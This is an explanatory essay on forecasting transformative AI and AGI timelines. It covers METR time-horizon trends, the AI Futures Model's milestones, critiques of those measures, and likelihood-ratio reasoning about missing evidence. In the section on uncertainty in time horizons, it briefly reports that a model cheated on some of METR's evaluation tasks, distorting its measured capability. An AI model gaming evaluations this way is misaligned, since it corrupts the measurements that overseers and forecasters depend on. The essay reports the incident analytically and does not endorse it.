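# Is transformative AI closer than it appears? How to reason when the signs are missing or hard to read

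## What "near" means and which signs are missing

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, company heads and forecasters have argued for years about when it might arrive, and by late 2026 a good number of them expect it within a few years. Yet most people still go to the same jobs, and national statistics look much as they did before. The forecast may be wrong, or the signs may be out of public view, late, or visible but misunderstood. Each possibility needs a different check, and all of the checks depend on what exactly someone expects to be near.

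### The milestones

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) originally defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. That left a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. It includes AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to cause such a transition. It also includes AI that could do, at about the same cost as people, the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016 or behind more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also count if they became the main driver of a transition.

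The two versions of the definition can be met years apart. An AI that can do most jobs meets the detailed version as soon as it exists, even if nobody has put it to work, while the shorter version requires the transition itself. The shorter version, which defines transformative AI by its effect, is in general use and sets a very high bar. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, perhaps because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". The industrial revolution changed six measures of human welfare and power more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

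Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformative AI does not require AGI, since a system that only sped up science could be enough. Definitions of AGI vary, and people already disagree about whether it has arrived. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra disputed this in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, giving the counter-example that the model could not run a vending machine at a profit.

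The argument resumed in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither offered a definition or a test. A test would not have settled the argument, because the result can depend on how the model is connected. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that an AI must work out without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software connection and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

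Some forecasters have therefore turned to narrower milestones. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) mostly avoids the term AGI and tracks, among other things, the automation of AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an Automated Coder as AI for which the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a later stage, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

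The exact definitions limit how much computing power each system can use. An Automated Coder must keep a project moving as fast as its human programmers would without AI, while using at most 5% of the project's computing power. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be as good at choosing experiments and learning from them as a staff in which everyone matched the top researcher, while using 1% of the computing power.

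Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone. A company could pass either milestone and keep every employee, as long as people and AI together still did better than AI alone, so the change might not appear in its payroll.

### The same facts, different dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three moments: when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workplaces take it up; and when it begins to show in productivity, jobs or security on a large scale. (Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers at RAND then checked and revised.) The paper gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both can be right, and they might even agree on everything that happens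 in between, yet give answers fifteen years apart when asked when AI will "arrive".

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of human occupations. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the wording that AI Futures Project quotes is "all human occupations becoming fully automatable", which is about what machines could do. A machine better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so deployment probably does not explain the gap. Much of the 69-year difference may instead reflect how easily phrasing sways people who have not worked out a forecast in detail.

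Shared definitions do not remove the disagreement either. A forecaster's "timeline" is their probability distribution over the date of a milestone, and their "median date" is the date by which they think it as likely as not to have arrived. The *Q2.5* update gives its three authors' median dates for the Automated Coder as of August 2026, which range from November 2027 to January 2030 even though the three work together and use the same model. Two forecasters can also disagree in opposite directions on different milestones. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland did, but expected AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks later than he did.

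### Three ways to miss a sign

A sign here is an observation that is more likely if the milestone is near than if it is far off. There are at least three ways a milestone can be close, or even past, without a person seeing any sign of it.

**A company may have the ability and not show it.** Ordinary life outside the company would look the same either way, so the useful evidence is what comes out of the company through staff accounts, published measurements and reports by outside evaluators. Without that evidence, even people who study the matter full-time can be badly wrong. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues learned that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own model-based forecasts had given under a 4% chance to an AI-driven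 speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's estimate.

**An AI ability may be public before its effects have spread.** The lag between AI gaining an ability and an effect showing in public data is easy to forget. A participant in a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. Another reader replied that employment in those fields should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet on it. The second reader allowed no time for the lag. The original claim was about what AI could do, and employers would still have to buy it, reorganise around it and dismiss people.

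**People may misread public signs**, in either direction. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) treats the growth of AI companies' revenue as perhaps the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade. Yarrow Bouchard replied in the comments that the same growth fits an investment bubble, or useful but narrow products that will not lead to AGI anytime soon, and that nobody should extend a trend without knowing what causes it. More revenue data would help them less than an observation on which their explanations differ, such as what customers do with the systems and whether they keep paying.

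### What is visible in December 2026

Progress in mathematics is now hard to misread. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. AI solved one in September 2026. In programming, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Revenue growth is just as clear, whatever it implies about transformative AI. In December 2025, AI Futures Project put the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies at around $20 billion. By early May 2026, a commenter on Schubert's essay, citing a news report, said Anthropic alone was approaching $45 billion a year.

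Figures for growth and employment show nothing comparable. About 61% of American adults were working or looking for work in the spring of 2026, within the range of 58 to 67% seen since the 1940s. It is also hard to see what is happening inside the companies. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, which could mean a modest gain or a very large one.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

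A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. The bet on Astral Codex Ten used those odds, so the believer would lose $1,000 or win $3,000 and would break even at exactly 25%. But the bet was on employment collapsing, and the 25% was the probability of the ability arriving in time. Suppose the believer thought that, even if the ability came in time, employment had only a one in three chance of collapsing by the end of 2027. The probability of winning would fall to about 8%, and a fair bet would have to pay $11,000 for the same $1,000 stake.

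New evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For AI timelines, the claim is that the milestone is near.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that the neighbours are back from holiday, then sees in the evening that their windows are dark. The windows are dark on 20% of evenings when the neighbours are home and on 90% of evenings when they are away. On the other 10%, a lamp on a timer comes on. The likelihood ratio of dark windows is 20/90, or 2/9, so odds of 1 to 3 become 2 to 27, and the probability drops from 25% to about 7%. If a light had been on, the ratio would have been 80/10, or 8, and the probability would have risen to about 73%.

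At noon, the same dark windows would be very weak evidence. Few people have their lights on then, whether or not they are home, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimate stays at about 25%. Similarly, if companies keep their progress secret or employment figures lag by a long time, outsiders may see the same thing whether or not transformative AI is near. Misreading a sign is a different problem. Two people can see the same light in the window, and one may think someone is home while the other thinks the light is on a timer.

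### "What if AGI is near?"

People were already worrying about this in 2021, when AI was far weaker. *What if AGI is near?*, a short essay on an internet forum, listed reasons to think AGI might be close and asked what anyone could still do about it. It began with the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI will keep improving as developers build larger models. It cited Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, as saying that models in development were already dramatically better than those of 2020. It predicted that some organisation would build far larger models even if OpenAI held back, because hardware was getting cheaper and the methods were public. It also predicted that alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people want, would not be solved within a few years.

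Much of this held up. Gwern judged the hypothesis sound in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), two years after GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had prompted much of the excitement, and AI has improved enormously since. Other organisations joined in, and Sarma and colleagues count four leading companies that released major new models within 25 days at the end of 2025. This was due more to unprecedented spending than to cheap hardware. Alignment remains unsolved, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher.

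The essay was least accurate on its most specific number. It quoted the head of NVIDIA as expecting models with more than 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network, by 2023. That would have been about 570 times the size of GPT-3 (the essay said 1,000). No leading company released a model known to be that large by then, and AI improved anyway. The essay's main worry can't be scored because the essay neither defined AGI nor gave a date.

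One reader of the essay argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence to be alive in just the short stretch before AGI, so not seeing one around probably means that it is not very near, or that its abilities will grow slowly once it exists. Another reader objected that being alive at any moment close to AGI's arrival is just as unlikely. The argument also has a simpler fault. Nobody in 2021 would have seen an AGI whether it was five years away or fifty, so the likelihood ratio is one and the absence of AGI is not evidence for either timeline. To favor one over the other, the missing thing would have to be something that should appear before AGI does.

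## Making a dated forecast from trends

Forecasters who want to date one of these milestones usually start from a trend. They choose a measure that should rise as AI approaches the milestone, fit a line to past measurements, and decide what level would amount to the milestone. The forecast date is when the line reaches that level. Every step involves guesswork, so every number needs a range as well as a best estimate.

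The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it.

### How METR measures time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure to give benchmark scores a meaning in human terms. METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the result. The people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable time. Each AI attempts each task six times.

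Next, METR fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* were 1, the AI would reach 80% only on tasks a quarter as long, so a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would be a 10-hour horizon at 80%.

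A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is also closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project, and a new hire takes longer.

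The horizon has grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3, a leading model of spring 2025, at about 110 minutes. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

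Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. METR's original estimate, a doubling every seven months, means growing about 3.3-fold in a year. Some of the difference comes from the choice of starting year. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time was 196.5 days since 2019 but 130.8 days for models since 2023. The choice of tasks matters too. METR's older task set had given an estimate of 165.3 days for the period since 2023.

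### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in mid-September 2026, and a forecaster thinks the milestone requires a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 50 times as long, so the horizon must double about 5.6 times (the base-2 logarithm of 50). This would take about 23 months if each doubling takes four months, or about 40 months if each takes seven.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
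|---|---|---|
| One working year (2,000 hours) | August 2028 | December 2029 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | February 2029 | December 2030 |

Tripling the required level adds about 1.6 doublings, which is six months at the faster pace and eleven at the slower one. The doubling time makes a bigger difference here, 16 months or more. (Anyone who mistakes a working year for the 8,760 hours of a calendar year adds another eight months at the faster pace without noticing.)

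The starting point is uncertain as well. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a spread of 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months at the faster pace. The interval is wide because the old task set had few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

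Cheating can widen the range further. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks in June 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if the cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

The table also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the horizon would reach one year about five months sooner. All future doublings together would take only 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in January 2030, and even a forecaster who thought that no finite horizon was enough would get a date. This kind of acceleration would greatly change forecasts for demanding milestones, but a handful of noisy recent measurements aren't enough to tell whether it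 is happening.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model goes beyond extending a straight line on a chart by tracking effective compute. This is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upward for better algorithms. It grows through computing hardware, human researchers and AI's own contribution to research. In the model, the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. Nobody knows that level, so the project has to infer it from something measurable, and it first used time horizon.

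In April 2026 the model's authors moved their median dates for the Automated Coder earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists METR's new task set, new models and a shorter doubling time among the reasons. Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's from 5.5 to 4.5.

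Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier, roughly a third of the shift in Kokotajlo's median. The change was a judgement call and may well have been sensible, but a reader who saw only the new date could think the whole shift was a response to data.

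By August, Lifland and colleagues were dissatisfied with time horizon as the main anchor. They did not know what horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did, and people disagreed strongly about how far the trend would bend upwards. So they added two other anchors. Their favourite is programming uplift, which is how much faster programmers at the leading companies work with AI than without it.

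An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method extrapolates uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. For the simple version, Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for the added part, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

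This makes the level that corresponds to the milestone less of a guess, and raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by only about four months. But today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, gave an average estimate of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of about April 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

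The growth rate is based on the same kind of survey. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift that rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the added part rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters corrected for an unusually strong model and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. They acknowledged that employees probably overestimate the uplift, but argued that the growth would still be real unless the overestimation was getting worse. It could have been, since enthusiasm for AI programming tools rose sharply over the same months and the survey had no control group.

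An experiment can measure AI uplift better than a survey. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5, with eight hours to speed up AI training code. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares one AI with another, so it doesn't show how much either adds over working without AI. It was also a pilot on a single task. But repeating the experiment with each new model could measure the growth in uplift without relying on people's own estimates of their productivity.

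The other new anchor is revenue. Lifland and colleagues fitted the yearly revenue of the leading AI company against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, and guessed how much a company would earn when it reached the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

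All three anchors gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without realising it. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

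Lifland then adjusted the model's output by hand, moving his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published another revision with earlier dates.

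### Objections to the time horizon

Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University's Stern School of Business, found so many compounding errors in the method behind METR's graph that he recommends against letting the graph change one's views at all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also called it misguided to use the graph to predict what future AI will be able to do.

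The human completion times are an obvious weak point. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. For some tasks nobody succeeded, and the time is an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

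A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace, so the human times alone don't seem to justify Witkin's advice to ignore the graph. But the trend itself could be off if METR's most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

Another criticism is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moving through the 2-to-30-minute range would have seemed to improve faster than they really did.

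That can't explain the recent pace, however. Between o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and Astra's working week in September 2026 there are about 4.4 doublings in 17 months, or one every four months, and all of them lie above the easy stretch. (The two figures come from different task sets, so the calculation is rough.)

#### Clean tasks and messy work

More seriously, tasks that a program can score may not represent the work people are paid for. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. METR's tasks are also the kind that companies can most easily train AI to do by trial and error, because a computer can check the answers.

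The November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

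The time horizon can vary enormously with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% success on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% success on the same tasks, it predicted a horizon more like hours or days. A forecaster could report any of these figures as the time horizon.

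Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's measure with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. Converting from the Epoch index, Naam estimated METR's 80% horizon for the best models of early September at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). The gaps fell to 33 and 41 times when Naam compared the same models on both measures.

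How far these ratios push back a forecast date depends on the growth rate. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if the real-work horizon doubles every four months, as METR's does, it runs 20 months behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports something like this beyond software, with similar exponential trends at very different levels in areas such as self-driving and computer use.

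If the real-work horizon grows more slowly, the delay gets longer every year. Getting from 12 minutes to a working year takes 13.3 doublings, which would take until early 2031 at four months per doubling, or until about 2040 at one year per doubling, a pace chosen only for illustration. Naam reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, and this is the strongest evidence against the early dates.

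But company records are not a controlled test either. Naam discusses the objection that some recorded tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks of a given length are impossible or too badly described to complete, no AI can reach 80% on them. Employees also tend to give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. Four months of data from OpenAI are not enough to distinguish these explanations from slow progress. Researchers could distinguish them by giving each new model the same set of messy tasks and having people score the work without knowing which model did it.

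#### Learning efficiency

Some people think the trend doesn't measure intelligence. A person can learn a new job from a few examples and some correction, while current AI needs a huge amount of practice. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, has long argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. On this view, a rising time horizon mostly reflects how much practice companies have paid for, and the trend would carry over badly to work where examples are scarce or each attempt takes months.

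The best reply comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's own tests, which consists of unfamiliar puzzles. Astra scored as high as 99.9% on it, so AI can learn some new things quickly. But a puzzle is much smaller than a job, and Astra's result doesn't show that an AI could learn as much in six months on the job as a new employee does.

The objection that AI learns inefficiently also affects some milestones more than others. Programming offers plenty of examples, and computers can check many of the results, so companies can make up for inefficient learning by giving their models more practice. Inefficient learning is therefore a stronger reason to expect a late AGI than a late Automated Coder. The gap between the two milestones would shrink if automated programmers helped find more efficient ways of learning.

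### Which dates does caution favour?

Stefan Schubert argues that a late forecast for transformative AI is no longer the cautious default. Early forecasts used to depend on bold theories about what larger models would do, while anyone who expected the next decade to resemble the last could point to a long record of overpromising. But AI's abilities and revenue have since grown so fast that continued growth would lead to very large effects within a decade, so a sceptic must now explain why the trends will break.

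Yarrow Bouchard replied that nobody should extend a trend without knowing its cause, which is correct as a general warning. Anthropic's yearly revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. That trend will certainly break, because six more years at the same rate would bring revenue to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 20 times world output.

An early forecast only needs the trend to last about two more years at its recent pace. That would bring the time horizon to one year, which is 5.6 doublings away, and there have been more than four doublings since the spring of 2025. Someone who expects the trend to fail sooner needs a better reason than "exponential growth always ends", which gives no date.

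*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the recent speed of progress to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Companies were using a small share of their computing power on it and could increase that share quickly, but not forever. The post predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 it had not slowed, and METR's doubling time was, if anything, slightly shorter. A slowdown in 2027 remains plausible.

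Schubert is right that late dates need an argument as much as early ones do, but caution doesn't favour early dates either. A cautious forecaster would give substantial weight both to the trend continuing and to it breaking, and so would forecast a wide range of dates. Lifland's forecast has such a range, with a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070.

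### Current forecasts and their definitions

Company leaders have given some of the earliest dates. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its head, Dario Amodei, has described such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it is unlikely to come true and could have been more precise.

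| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | Early 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027; 80% range January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029; 80% range January 2027 to January 2050 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | AGI | Median about 2029 |
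| Eli Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030; 80% range June 2027 to October 2070 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every possible task | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | All human occupations fully automatable | Median 2116 |

The three AI Futures forecasts are also conditional. Since August, AI Futures has been forecasting what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who expects regulation could accept all of the reasoning and still give a later date.

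The survey is three years old, and many of its respondents might answer differently now, but some experts still forecast late dates. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a median of 2050 in June 2026. Whether that date can be compared with Kokotajlo's 2027 depends on the exact question each one answers, since wording changed the 2023 answers so much.

Different definitions explain some of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the survey's, but none of the 26 months between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. Halstead thinks it quite unlikely that more than five years would pass between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, after accounting for AI's help with designing and making hardware. Adding five years to Halstead's median gives early 2034, still 13 years before the survey's 2047. Some of that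 gap may exist because the survey's milestone includes physical work, and some because the survey is older. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

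## How much a missing sign should change the forecast

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates several times in 2026, mostly because of new models and new measurements. Deciding how much to revise a forecast is harder when expected news doesn't come. A missing sign can be strong evidence that a milestone is far off, or almost no evidence at all, and a fairly simple calculation shows which.

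### Writing the signs down first

The arithmetic is the same as for the neighbours' dark windows, but a forecaster should do most of the work before looking:

1. State the milestone and a date, so that "near" has a definite meaning.
2. Name a sign, where it would appear and by when.
3. Estimate how likely the sign is if the milestone is near, and how likely it is if not.
4. When the deadline passes, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio for what actually happened.

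Suppose someone gives a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a leading company will have an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. If one will, they think there is a 60% chance that an outside evaluator will report by the end of 2027 that AI progress is at five times its historical pace. If not, they think the chance of such a report is 10%.

The deadline passes without a report. The chance of seeing no report was 40% if the milestone is near and 90% if not, so the likelihood ratio is 4/9. This changes the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 9, so the estimated probability that the milestone is near falls from 20% to 10%.

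Now suppose the sign is an employee saying in public that the company no longer needs its programmers. Few employees would risk their jobs to say so, and some would exaggerate, so the chance that someone says it might be 10% if the milestone is near and 5% if not. If nobody says it, the ratio is 90/95 and the estimate falls only to about 19%. It would take 15 independent missing signs this weak to lower the estimate as much as the missing report did.

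| Sign | Chance if near | Chance if not near | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Employee's claim | 10% | 5% | 33% | 19% |

The chances are guesses, and when a sign is missing, the guess that usually matters most is the chance of seeing it if the milestone is near. Raising that chance from 60% to 80% for the evaluator's report would lower the final estimate from 10% to about 5%. The chance of seeing the report if the milestone is not near matters much less. Lowering it from 10% to 1% would barely change the estimate, because the chance of the report being missing would only rise from 90% to 99%. When the sign does appear, this second guess usually matters most. If the report had only a 1% chance of appearing by mistake or for some other reason, seeing it would raise the estimate to 94%.

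This is why a sign's absence can be much stronger evidence than its presence. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses chess as an example. If computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but IBM's Deep Blue could play it well in 1996 and AGI did not follow. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that competent chess programs exist in 99% of the cases where AGI is near and in half of the cases where it isn't. If we initially put the chance that AGI is near at 20%, the absence of such programs would lower it to 0.5%, while their presence would raise it only to 33%.

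A missing sign should also change the forecast less if its deadline hasn't passed. If the evaluator's report was equally likely to come in any month of 2027, its absence by the end of June would have lowered the estimate only to about 16%. In February it is too early to say that the sign has failed to appear, because the report could still come in any of the next ten months.

Writing the numbers down beforehand makes it harder to cheat, because afterwards almost anyone can persuade themselves that they had expected whatever happened.

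### Signs with a common cause

Suppose three signs are missing: the evaluator's report, a similar measurement from the company itself, and accounts from its staff. Each had a 60% chance of appearing if the milestone is near and a 10% chance if not. Multiplying the odds by 4/9 three times lowers the estimate from 20% to about 2%.

That would be right only if the three signs were independent of each other, given whether the milestone is near. But a company that wants to keep its progress quiet can refuse the evaluator access, publish nothing and warn its staff not to talk, all at once. In the extreme case, all three signs appear together or not at all. Three missing signs then provide only as much evidence as one, so the estimate should be 10%.

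Most real cases lie in between. A forecaster can handle them by estimating how likely all three signs would be to be missing together if the milestone were near. Treating the signs as independent gives 6%, but if there is a 40% chance that the company keeps everything quiet, the probability is at least 40%.

Output per worker, employment and wages could also all stay flat for the same reason, which is that companies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. Three flat figures are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent signs would be.

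People who expect transformative AI soon can make the mistake of counting related signs that have appeared as independent evidence. Progress in mathematics, programming and benchmark scores comes largely from the same companies spending more on the same methods. If three such signs each had a likelihood ratio of 6, counting them as independent would raise a 20% forecast to 98%, while counting them as one sign would raise it to 60%.

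### Two mistakes about silence

The lack of signs is often weaker evidence that AGI is far away than some people think. Going from 20% to 1% because one sign is missing requires believing that the sign would have appeared in about 96% of the cases where the milestone is near, still assuming a 10% chance that it would appear otherwise. That may be true of chess, but it is hard to believe about anything a company could keep secret.

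Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that no event will make it socially acceptable for everyone to react at once, and points out that published work lags behind the best knowledge in the field. In reply, a commenter called Sarah accepted that a strong AI could in principle already exist in a secret laboratory, but counted the lack of any evidence for one as weak evidence against it, which is about right.

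Other people treat missing signs as proof of secrecy. In 1942, for example, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, took the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as a sign that they were planning some. Sabotage would surely have made him more suspicious too, so neither outcome could have counted in their favour.

This breaks a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Before looking, a person's estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would have after looking, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example of the evaluator's report, the overall chance of a report is 20%:

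(20% × 60%) + (80% × 10%) = 20%

The original estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, one after seeing a report and one after seeing none, each weighted by the chance of that result. So if one result would raise the estimate, the other must lower it.

The secrecy argument is partly correct. The original 20% combines a 12% chance that the milestone is near and the report will appear with an 8% chance that it is near and the report won't. The report's absence rules out the first possibility and raises the second to 10%. "It is near and they are hiding it" has therefore become more likely, but the overall chance that the milestone is near has halved, from 20% to 10%.

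Someone who is sure that companies would hide everything can reasonably leave the estimate at 20%, because silence would then be equally likely whether or not the milestone is near. To raise the estimate, they would need a further reason to think that silence is *more* likely if the milestone is near.

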